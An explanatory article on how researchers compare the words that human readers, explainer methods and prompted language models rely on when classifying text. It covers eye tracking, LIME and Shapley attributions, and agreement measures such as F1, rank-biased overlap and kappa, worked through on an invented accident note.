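# Measuring agreement between the words humans, explainers and language models rely on when classifying text

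## How evidence words are obtained from readers, explainers and language models

Text classification means assigning a text to one of several categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, and fall or burn for a hospital's accident note. People do this, as do classifiers, which are programs trained on texts that people have already labelled, and large language models such as ChatGPT, which can attempt the task from a written instruction alone. Evidence words are the words that a person or model supposedly relied on to classify a text, whatever method picked them out. Researchers compare people's evidence words with models' in the hope of learning whether the two reach their decisions on similar grounds.

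The example here is an accident note whose cause of injury is classified as cut, fall, struck, burn, motor vehicle or other. The note and the lists and scores below are invented.

> Slipped on wet tiles by pool, fell and cut chin on step.

Suppose that a reader, a classifier and a language model all choose "fall". Their top three evidence words might look like this:

| Rank | Reader (longest fixations) | Explainer applied to the classifier | Language model asked for its evidence |
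|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chin | fell | slipped |
| 2 | tiles | slipped | fell |
| 3 | slipped | step | wet |

Only "slipped" appears in every column, but the columns record different things. The reader's column records where the eyes rested. If the reader had highlighted words instead, it would record what the reader reported. The explainer's column records how a classifier's score responds to the words in the text, and the language model's column contains text the model generated in reply to a question. These measurements may yield different words even when the reader, the classifier and the language model agree on the label.

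### Readers

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). An eye tracker measures the position of the gaze hundreds of times a second. Software then sorts the measurements into fixations and saccades, for instance by how fast the eye was moving, and assigns each fixation to the word at that position. In *Comparing human text classification performance and explainability*, Venkatesh, Jaiswal and Nanda (2024) recorded the gaze of 51 people 250 times a second while they sorted accident notes into the six causes above. In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 measurements a second from 360 people reading newspaper articles. They also set the lines of text far apart, so that fewer fixations would be assigned to the wrong line, and recalibrated the tracker when the gaze signal drifted.

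Fixation count is the number of times the gaze came to rest on a word, a measure that *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal* describes as a cornerstone of eye-tracking research. Fixation duration is how long the gaze rested there. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* lists several versions, including the length of the first fixation on a word, the time spent on the word before the eyes first leave it, and the total time including later returns. Readers skip some words on the first pass, and those words have a fixation time only if the eyes return to them.

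Gaze words are the words a reader looks at most often or for longest, though neither measure shows why the reader looked at them. Venkatesh and colleagues listed the top ten words by each measure. The two rankings can differ. If a reader glances at "fell" three times and stares once at a misspelt "tyles", "fell" ranks first by count, but "tyles" may rank first by duration.

The alternative is to ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label. These marked words are called human rationales. Procedures for collecting them vary. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of film reviews that were annotated differently. In one set, about eight annotators per sentence chose a label and then marked the parts that supported their choice, so they were reporting on their own decision. In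 the other, two annotators with linguistic training were given the correct label and marked the parts that supported it, which meant making a case for someone else's decision.

Annotators rarely mark exactly the same words, so researchers have to merge their marks. For the reviews with about eight annotators each, Brandl and Eberle dropped the annotators who had chosen the wrong label, averaged the remaining annotators' marks and applied a cut-off of one half. The resulting list is roughly a majority vote and may not match any single annotator's list.

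### Explainers

An explainer is a method that gives each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed to a model's output. That output is usually the probability, or an unscaled score, that a classifier assigns to one category. The words with the highest attribution scores become the evidence words.

Occlusion is the simplest explainer. Run the classifier on the full text and note its score for the category. Delete one word, run the classifier again and subtract the new score from the old. Then put the word back and move on to the next. In the notation of Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, the attribution score of a word w in a text x is

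a(w) = f(x) − f(x₋w),

where f is the model's score and x₋w is the text without w. Suppose the classifier gives the accident note a probability of 0.90 for "fall". Without "cut" the probability rises to 0.94, so "cut" gets −0.04: it counted against "fall", presumably because it points to a different category. Without "slipped" the probability drops to 0.87, and without "fell" to 0.86, so these words get 0.03 and 0.04.

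Those numbers are surprisingly small for the two most obvious words in the note. When either word is deleted, the other keeps the probability high. Deleting both lowers it to 0.30, but occlusion deletes only one word at a time, so it doesn't measure their combined effect.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many words at once. It first rewrites the text as a row of ones and zeros, one for each distinct word, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. It then keeps a random selection of the words, itself of random size, deletes the rest and runs the classifier on what remains. After many such rounds there is a table of word subsets, each with its score. LIME weights every subset by its closeness to the original text, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally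 it fits a linear model to the table:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. Fitting sets the coefficients so that g is as close as possible, in weighted squared error, to the classifier's scores. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution score of word i. To keep the list readable, Ribeiro and colleagues limit it to K words. A first regression selects the words and a second sets their coefficients. In the accident note, many random subsets lack both "slipped" and "fell" and score low, so the regression gives both words substantial weight.

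LIME's explanation is a linear approximation of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can also be slow. Explaining a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, but Huang and colleagues, who had to send every sample to ChatGPT, needed about 20 minutes per explanation even after cutting the number of samples to an average of 183 per sentence.

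An explainer is useful because it can show that a classifier relies on words a sensible reader would never highlight. In an example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy, but for one message LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

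In cooperative game theory, Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to describe LIME and several other explainers in a single framework. The words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. A word's Shapley value is the weighted average of how much the score changes when the word joins each subset S of the other words, with weights |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of words. If only "slipped" and "fell" are treated as players and the rest of the note is fixed, "slipped" adds 0.56 when "fell" is absent and 0.03 when it is present, so its value is 0.295. The value of "fell" is 0.305, and the two values sum to 0.60, the amount the pair adds to the score. A twelve-word text has 4,096 subsets, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. One of Lundberg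 and Lee's estimators is LIME's regression with different weights.

Gradient times input requires access to the inside of a neural network, which receives each word as a list of numbers. The method calculates how fast the category score changes as each number changes, multiplies that rate by the number itself (xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ), and adds up the products for each word. Multiplying by the number converts the score's sensitivity to that number into the number's contribution to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of future capital from two investments, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The forecast is far more sensitive to x₂, but investing 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second yields 1,050 from the first and only 100 from the second. The method is quick because one forward and one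 backward pass through the network cover every word, however long the text.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the category score backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same at every layer down to the input. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, extended the method to text by summing the shares of all the numbers that represent a word. A positive sum counts for the category and a negative sum against it.

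Some of these methods give identical scores in simple networks. Occlusion and LRP do so in a purely linear network, and Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input when the network's only non-linear step sets negative numbers to zero. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply internal signals by one another, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs additional rules for these products.

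*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong using the product of 2, 3 and 4. Occlusion scores each number at 24, because setting any one of them to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0. A rule that splits the score evenly at every multiplication gives 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), even though the function is the same. "The words the classifier used" is therefore always shorthand for the words that one particular explainer ranked highest.

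### Prompted language models

Anyone can ask a language model directly which words mattered to its classification, without running a separate explainer. The words it lists in reply are its cited words, which the literature calls an extractive self-explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts such lists with redaction, where the model returns the whole text with the important words blanked out.

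Researchers can ask a language model which words in a text point to a label, or which words mattered to the model's own decision. Venkatesh and colleagues asked the first kind of question. They had ChatGPT choose a type of injury and then typed, "Which three words in the narrative are most indicative of the type of injury?" A nurse or a different language model could answer this without knowing what ChatGPT had decided or how. Huang and colleagues asked the second kind in one of their prompts, where they wanted to know how important each word of a film review was "to your classification".

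A prompt about the model's own classification can easily become one about the text itself. When Huang and colleagues requested only the top three words rather than a score for every word, they left out the phrase about "your classification" and requested the most significant words, ranked by how positive they were. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) deliberately varied the wording, referring to the sentiment of the paragraph, the sentiment "you" would assign or the sentiment "a human" would assign. They suspected that "you" might make a difference if the model had some ability to model itself.

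Asking a model which words it used does not guarantee that its answer describes how it classified the text. The model may choose words that people would find telling, just as it might if asked which words matter in the text. Its answer could still be right. Madsen and colleagues note that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it classifies and when it explains, would produce explanations consistent with its behaviour without any insight into itself.

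A language model can cite its evidence words before or after it gives the label. The order matters because each part of the output depends on what came before it, so words cited first can influence the label, while words cited afterwards may simply be chosen to fit it. Huang and colleagues tried both orders on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT classified 92% correctly when it gave only a label, 88% when it gave the label and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored the words first. These results differ by only three to seven sentences, so the ranking is uncertain, but they suggest that asking for evidence may change the classification. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each prompt as if it created a separate model, and ran occlusion and LIME under the same prompt as the word scores they were comparing.

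Brandl and Eberle also used both orders. They asked for the cited words after the label for film reviews and news articles. For claims about climate change, they asked for them before the overall verdict, because the human annotators had worked in that order.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and the deletion test

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. A list of evidence words can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction central to the evaluation of explanations, crediting earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with the words people highlight.

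Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though the marked words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They also argue against using correct labels in these tests, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Researchers often do not follow this advice. For example, Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that the model had misclassified.

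Researchers mostly use the deletion test instead. They remove or mask the words on the list and record how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the listed words are removed, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the listed words are kept, so a smaller drop is better. If the accident note's score falls from 0.90 to 0.25 without "fell", "slipped" and "step", the list's comprehensiveness is 0.65. If those three words alone still yield 0.84, its sufficiency is 0.06.

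Many commercial language models don't return a score suitable for this calculation. Madsen and colleagues therefore replaced the words the model had cited with a redaction marker and had it classify the text again, with "unknown" among the permitted answers. The list of cited words passes the test if the model can no longer determine the label. The second classification must run in a new session because the earlier conversation could influence it.

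Huang and colleagues point out that single-word deletion tests favour occlusion, because occlusion scores are themselves computed by deleting single words. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results can change from one task or model to the next.

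## Formulas for the overlap between two word lists

The formulas researchers can use to measure agreement between two lists of evidence words depend on what the lists contain. Highlighting usually gives a yes or no for every word in the text. Gaze words and cited words can be ranked by importance. An explainer gives every word a positive or negative score.

The calculations below all use one invented accident note of 20 distinct words:

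> Boy, six, climbed wet ladder behind garage, slipped off third rung, fell onto concrete path and broke his left wrist.

Suppose a person labels the note "fall", highlights five words, ranks them, and marks each as counting for "fall" (+) or against it (−). A classifier chooses the same label, and an explainer scores all 20 words for that label. The five words with the largest scores, ignoring sign, make up the second list.

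| Rank | Person | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fell (+) | fell (+0.30) |
| 2 | slipped (+) | concrete (+0.18) |
| 3 | ladder (+) | ladder (−0.15) |
| 4 | wet (+) | slipped (+0.12) |
| 5 | climbed (+) | wrist (+0.08) |

The lists share "fell", "slipped" and "ladder". A negative score for "ladder" would make sense if most ladders in the training notes had toppled onto someone, making the word evidence for "struck". The explainer's next words after the top five are "path", "wet", "broke", "left", "boy", "garage" and "climbed", in that order.

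### Overlap without order

Call the person's list A and the explainer's list B. The simplest measures only count words:

top-k agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |A|

F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

|A ∩ B| is the number of shared words. Top-k agreement needs two lists of the same length k, and here it is 3/5, or 0.60. Precision is the share of the explainer's words that the person highlighted, recall is the share of the person's words that the explainer found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. With five words on each side, all three are also 0.60. They separate when the lengths differ. The explainer's top ten includes "wet" as well, so recall rises to 4/5 while precision drops to 4/10, and F1 is 0.53.

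Precision assumes that the person marked everything relevant. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) caution that annotators in *ERASER*, their benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, generally marked enough evidence to justify the label, but not necessarily all of it. The word "concrete" therefore lowers the explainer's precision even if the person would have accepted it as evidence.

Jaccard overlap divides the shared words by all the words that appear on either list:

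J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/7 = 0.43

For any pair of lists, J = F1 / (2 − F1), so Jaccard is lower than F1 unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common. A score of 0.43 in one paper and 0.60 in another can mean the same amount of overlap if the first is Jaccard and the second is F1.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses agreement@k, which has a less familiar scale. For each word in at least one list, it calculates the share of lists containing that word, then averages those shares. In the example, three words score 1 and four score 0.5, which gives 5/7, or 0.71. For two lists, the result always equals (1 + J)/2, so its minimum is 0.5, when the lists have no words in common.

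The measures so far treat each word separately, but people often highlight phrases, so ERASER includes a span score. A span is an unbroken run of words, and the person's five words form three of them: "climbed wet ladder", "slipped" and "fell". An explainer's span counts as a match if its Jaccard overlap with one of the person's spans exceeds 0.5. "Ladder" covers only a third of "climbed wet ladder", so it doesn't match. "Slipped" and "fell" do, so precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3 and the span F1 is 0.50. If the explainer had picked "wet" instead of "concrete", "wet ladder" would have covered two thirds of the phrase, and the span F1 would have risen to 0.86, while the F1 for single words would have risen only to 0.80.

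### Ranks and signs

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations. The interviewees described differences in the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all of them thought that raw scores from different explainers were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues built six measures on these answers, none of which directly compares the size of the scores.

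Four of the measures count words in the two top-k lists and divide by k.

| Measure | A shared word counts if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | it is in both lists | fell, slipped, ladder: 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | it also has the same rank | fell, ladder: 0.40 |
| Sign agreement | it also has the same sign | fell, slipped: 0.40 |
| Signed rank agreement | it has the same rank and sign | fell: 0.20 |

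Feature agreement is another name for top-k agreement. Rank agreement is strict, because one extra word near the top shifts every later word out of position. If the explainer put "concrete" first and then followed the person's order exactly, feature agreement would be 0.80 and rank agreement would be 0. The two measures that use signs are best suited to comparing explainers with each other, since gaze words and highlighted words normally have no sign.

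Feature agreement also depends on how "top" is defined. Krishna and colleagues select the words whose scores have the largest absolute values. If the explainer's list instead held the five words with the highest positive scores, "path" would replace "ladder" and feature agreement would fall to 0.40.

The other two measures look at the order of a chosen set of words, which can be the whole text. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. When there are no ties, its formula is

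r = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks within the set. Take the three shared words as the set. The person's order is fell, slipped, ladder and the explainer's is fell, ladder, slipped, so the differences are 0, 1 and 1, and r = 1 − 12/24 = 0.50. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both lists put in the same order. The lists agree that "fell" outranks each of the other two and disagree about "slipped" and "ladder", which makes 2/3, or 0.67. As Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, note, the correlation runs from −1 to +1 while the other five measures run from 0 to 1.

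Computing the correlation over only the shared words overstates agreement, because it leaves out every word that appears in only one list. If all 20 words are used, the order of the unimportant words affects the correlation as much as the order of the top ones, even though most words in a text matter little to either side.

### A yes/no list against a full set of scores

Keeping only an explainer's five highest-scoring words discards information. "Wet" and "climbed" fell outside the explainer's top five, but top-k agreement is the same whether they ranked sixth and seventh or last.

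The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, doesn't require choosing a single cut-off. The curve plots the share of highlighted words found against the share of unhighlighted words wrongly included as the cut-off moves down the ranking. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with ties counting as half. The note has 5 highlighted and 15 unhighlighted words, which make 75 pairs. Ranked by size of score, the highlighted words come 1st, 3rd, 4th, 7th and 12th, with 0, 1, 1, 3 and 7 unhighlighted words above them. That puts 12 pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 63/75, or 0.84. If "wet" and "climbed" had come last, the AUROC would have been 0.57, but top-5 agreement would still have been 0.60.

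Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, reports both F1 and AUROC when comparing explainers with human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve instead. A common way to estimate it is to take the precision at the rank of each highlighted word and average the results:

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7 + 5/12) / 5 = 0.68

This figure depends more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. Moving a highlighted word from 2nd place to 1st changes it far more than moving one from 12th to 11th, while both moves change AUROC by the same amount if each passes one unhighlighted word.

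### Rank-biased overlap

Sometimes both lists have an order but one is longer, as when a person ranks five words and a model returns ten. Search engines raise a similar problem, since their results for one query overlap only partly and nobody reads to the end. For such rankings Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives high ranks more weight than low ones. In the notation of Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, it works out the agreement A at every depth d, meaning the number of words common to the first d places of both lists, divided by d. It then takes a weighted sum:

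RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ pᵈ · A(d)

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1. The comparison covers five ranks on average at p = 0.8, ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. In the example, agreement at depths 1 to 5 is 1.00, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.60. The sum has infinitely many terms, so the usual estimate assumes that agreement stays at 0.60 beyond depth 5. This gives 0.65 with p = 0.9 and 0.79 with p = 0.5, because the lower p puts more weight on the shared first word.

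RBO also has lower and upper bounds, which show how much the unseen ranks could change the score. With p = 0.9, they are 0.45 and 0.87, a very wide range for two five-word lists. The lower bound assumes that no further words match. That is possible for two search engines, but two rankings of the same 20 words must have all their words in common by rank 20. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares complete rankings of a fixed set of features, so it can run the sum to the last rank, where agreement is always 1. It sets p to 1 − 1/n for n features, which would be 0.95 for this note.

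If the person stops at five words and the explainer's list has ten, the estimate gives each of the person's missing words a 0.60 probability of matching, which is the agreement at depth 5. The explainer's seventh word is "wet", so RBO rises to 0.70.

### The size of k

The agreement values used to compute RBO are also the top-k agreement for k from 1 to 5. The same two rankings agree 100% at k = 1, 50% at k = 2 and 75% at k = 4. At k = 20 they agree 100% again, because both lists contain every word in the note. At k = 15, any two lists from a 20-word text must share at least ten words.

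In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) list studies that fixed k at 1, 2, 5 or 10. Krishna and colleagues set k to 11 for news sentences, a quarter of their average length. Another option is to set k to a proportion of each text's length, such as 10%, on the assumption that longer texts contain more evidence.

When human rationales are available, researchers often use them to set k. Mihaila used the average number of highlighted words in each dataset, which was 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judgements of grammaticality. This limits the score when a rationale is longer or shorter than average. If someone highlighted 5 words and the explainer must return 15, F1 cannot exceed 10/20, or 0.50, even if the explainer finds all five. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) sets k separately for each text,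 to the number of words in the merged human rationale. The lists then have equal lengths, but the explainer is given the length of the rationale it is tested against.

In their 2023 paper, Kamp and colleagues derive k from the scores. A word makes the list if its score is above the average for the text and higher than both neighbours' scores. They tried this on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One explainer's lists averaged 4.5 words per pair and another's 7.3, while people had highlighted about four. A longer list is more likely to share words with any other list, so list length may account for part of a difference in agreement between explainers.

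### Ties and the unit of comparison

A yes/no list doesn't rank its words, so they are all tied. If the person in the example highlights five words without ranking them, those words share ranks 1 to 5. Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to compute RBO with ties. The first gives every tied item the top rank of its group, the second averages over all possible orders, and the third also corrects for the information that ties remove. In this example, with p = 0.9, the three methods give 0.54, 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.65 when the person ranked the words. For rank correlation, Schwarzschild and colleagues give tied words the average of the ranks they occupy.

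Top-k lists need a rule for ties at the cut-off. When three annotators highlight words, each word's score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are common, and Kamp and colleagues broke them at random. That adds noise, but a fixed rule can inflate the overlap. Suppose two explainers each give a non-zero score to only five words of a 20-word note, as LIME does when limited to five words. At k = 10, software that breaks ties by position in the text will fill the other five places in both lists with zero-scoring words from the beginning of the note. Corsi and Urbano found the same kind of inflation in search results when they broke ties by document number.

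Another approach gives all words outside the top k the same rank, the average of the remaining ranks. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) does this for database columns, then adds up the differences between each item's two ranks. In the 20-word note, the shared rank is (20 + 5 + 1)/2 = 13. The differences add up to 38 out of a possible 100, so the agreement is 1 − 38/100 = 0.62.

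Many language models split rare or long words into subword tokens, so an explainer may produce two scores for a word that a person highlighted once. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, "unloading" becomes "un" and "loading". If those pieces score 0.10 and 0.12, the whole word scores 0.12 if we take the maximum and 0.22 if we take the sum. Another word with a score of 0.15 would rank below "unloading" only if we take the sum. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* takes the maximum. Summing preserves the total for explainers whose scores add up to the model's output, but it favours words with many pieces. Mihaila converted in the other direction to train an explainer on human rationales, giving every piece of a word the same mark as the whole word.

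Repeated words pose a similar problem. An eye tracker records each occurrence separately, and gradient methods and LRP score each one, whereas LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, has one coefficient per distinct word. If "fell" occurs twice, and the person highlights the first occurrence while the explainer gives its top rank to the second, the two match only if words are compared by spelling rather than position. Comparing by spelling also requires merging the two scores. The usual options are again the sum and the maximum, and the sum tends to favour common words.

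Sometimes it makes more sense to compare phrases than single words. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", Kamp and colleagues found 1,951 cases where the plain gradient selected the noun. In 899 of them, gradient times input selected the article, so the two explainers disagreed on the word even though they selected the same phrase. When Kamp and colleagues counted a phrase as selected if any of its words was, average agreement@k between explainers rose from 0.61 to 0.69, which corresponds to a rise in Jaccard overlap from 0.22 to 0.38. Agreement@k between randomly shuffled lists rose less, from 0.54 to 0.57. In the accident note, treating "wet ladder" as one unit would raise Jaccard from 3/7 to 3/6. However, counting by phrase hides distinctions that can decide a label, such as whether the explainer chose "not" or "good" in "not good".

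Splitting phrases into words makes their ranking look more precise than it is. When ChatGPT's three "words" were phrases, Venkatesh and colleagues split them into as many as ten single words. This procedure would turn "slipped off third rung" into four evidence words, ranked by their order in the sentence, and would include "third" only because of the words around it.

Function words such as "the" and "of" can take up much of a list. Kamp and colleagues found that they made up roughly 40% of the top four words chosen by Integrated Gradients, an explainer that averages gradients between a blank input and the real text. An earlier study of question answering had found 10%. Punctuation filled about another tenth of the places for three of the gradient-based explainers. If researchers remove function words and punctuation before ranking, content words move up and overlap with highlighted words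 will often increase, whereas removing them after ranking leaves shorter lists of unequal length. Researchers who remove these words also assume that they are not evidence, but "off" and "onto" may well be evidence in an accident note, and "not" certainly can be in a film review.

### Averages and one-way counts

Suppose the explainer and the person each highlight 5 words in the accident note and share 3, then each highlight 20 in a longer report and share 4. The F1 scores are 0.60 and 0.20, which average 0.40. Pooling the words first gives 7 shared out of 25, or 0.28. Averaging counts every text equally, while pooling gives more weight to texts with many highlighted words. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, average over articles, whereas Mihaila reports figures for whole datasets. Pooling is riskier for AUROC because pooled AUROC compares the scores of words from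 different texts. Kamp and colleagues note that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so a decisive word in a long text may score lower than a trivial word in a short one.

Venkatesh and colleagues used a count that differs from all of these formulas. For each of the classifier's top five ranks, they counted the accident notes in which the word at that rank appeared anywhere in a reader's top ten. They did the same with ChatGPT's ten words.

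The score depends on which list supplies the top five words and which supplies the top ten. In the example, four of the person's top five words are in the explainer's top ten, so the score is 0.80. If the person's list continued with off, rung, third, onto and six, only three of the explainer's top five would be in the person's top ten, and the score would be 0.60. The two top tens would share four words, so their symmetric overlap would be 0.40.

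A one-way count measures coverage, or how often one side's strongest words appear on a longer list from the other. It counts a word fully even if the word ranks first on one list and tenth on the other, and it ignores words that appear only on the longer list. A reader could therefore spend most of their time on words the classifier never used without lowering the count.

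## Overlap expected by chance and agreement between human readers

The person and the explainer share three of their five evidence words for the accident note. Two lists chosen at random from the note would usually share a word or two, and two people reading it would probably not choose the same five words. Whether three is a high overlap depends on how many words random lists would share and how many two people would share.

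### Random lists

Suppose the person's list has a words and the text has n distinct words. If someone then draws b words at random, each of them has a probability of a/n of being on the person's list, so the average number of shared words is

E = ab/n.

For the accident note that is 5 × 5/20, or 1.25 words. The probability of sharing exactly r words follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

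P(r) = C(a, r) × C(n − a, b − r) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from n. The numerator is the number of lists that contain r of the person's words and b − r others. For r = 3, that is 10 × 105 = 1,050 of the 15,504 possible lists.

| Shared words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 19.4% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.006% |

Random lists share three or more words 7.3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, then, this one note doesn't rule out luck.

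Whether three shared words out of five is more than chance depends on the length of the text. In an eight-word headline, two random five-word lists share 3.1 words on average, so three is slightly below the chance average. In a 200-word report, the average is 0.125, and three or more shared words would occur about once in 13,000 tries. The one-way counts in the injury study also have a chance level, because a random list of b words from an n-word text includes any given word with probability b/n.

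Chance-corrected agreement puts such cases on one scale:

corrected agreement = (r − E) / (maximum r − E)

The chance-corrected score is 0 when the overlap equals the chance average and 1 when the overlap is at its maximum. The accident note scores (3 − 1.25)/(5 − 1.25) = 0.47, the headline −0.07 and the long report 0.59, although top-5 agreement is 0.60 in all three.

Kuncheva proposed this index for lists of equal length in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), because programs that select useful measurements for a classifier often select different ones on each run. Kuncheva compared ten random rankings at every list length. Their Jaccard overlap rose as the lists got longer, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

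Some papers instead report random results beside the real ones. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), random word scores reached an F1 of 0.222 against human rationales, with as many words selected as the rationale contained. The formula ab/n gives about the same value if people highlighted roughly 22% of the words. When whole spans had to match, the random scores reached only 0.003. An F1 of 0.25 in that dataset would therefore be barely above chance for single words but far above chance for spans. AUROC is easier to compare with chance because its chance value is 0.5 for a text of any length.

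### Cohen's kappa

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Here the items are the words of a text, and the categories are "evidence" and "not evidence". The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of words on which the raters agree. pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each said yes to the same number of words as before, but at random.

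In the accident note, both lists include 3 words and both leave out 13, so pₒ is 16/20, or 0.80. That looks high only because most words are on neither list. Each list includes a quarter of the words, so pₑ = 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and kappa is 0.175/0.375 = 0.47.

This is the same number as the corrected agreement, and for lists of equal length it always will be. With k words on each list,

1 − pₒ = 2(k − r)/n

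1 − pₑ = 2k(n − k)/n²

and therefore

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ) = (rn − k²)/(k(n − k)) = (r − k²/n)/(k − k²/n).

The last expression is Kuncheva's index.

The two measures differ when the lists have different lengths. The explainer's top ten contains four of the person's five words, while chance alone would give 2.5 on average. At most five words can match, so corrected agreement is (4 − 2.5)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.60. Kappa replaces that maximum with the average length of the lists, 7.5, and comes to 0.30. Even if the top ten contained all five of the person's words, kappa would be only 0.50. Kappa therefore penalizes the explainer for returning ten words when the person chose five, which may or may not be what a researcher wants.

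*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) derives a chance-corrected index for more than two lists, which can differ in length. The paper proves that this index equals Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for any number of raters.

In long texts, the correction for chance hardly matters. Kappa becomes equivalent to F1 when there are very many items that nobody selects, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) point out in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. For the 200-word report, F1 is 0.60 and kappa is 0.59. Brandl and Eberle calculate kappa separately for each text and then average the results.

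### What the null model takes for granted

A null model describes how two lists would be produced if nothing of interest connected them. Nogueira and colleagues explicitly state the usual one, in which every list of a given length is equally likely. This is rather unrealistic for evidence words, because hardly anyone would give "and" or "his" as the reason for classifying the accident note as a fall. If two people who know nothing about accidents both skipped such words, their lists would still overlap more than this null model predicts.

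A stricter null model draws only from words that somebody might sensibly choose. Five of the note's 20 words are function words ("behind", "off", "onto", "and" and "his"), and another five ("boy", "six", "garage", "third" and "left") give little information about the accident or the injury. Excluding all ten leaves ten content words: "climbed", "wet", "ladder", "slipped", "rung", "fell", "concrete", "path", "broke" and "wrist". Both lists come entirely from these ten, so the overlap is still three.

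| Random lists draw from | Average shared | Three or more shared | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 words | 1.25 | 7.3% | 0.47 |
| 15 content words | 1.67 | 16.7% | 0.40 |
| 10 content words about the accident or injury | 2.50 | 50% | 0.20 |

Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from Fleiss on which agreement is poor below 0.40 and intermediate to good from 0.40 to 0.75. Agreement between the same two lists can be below or above 0.40, depending on the pool.

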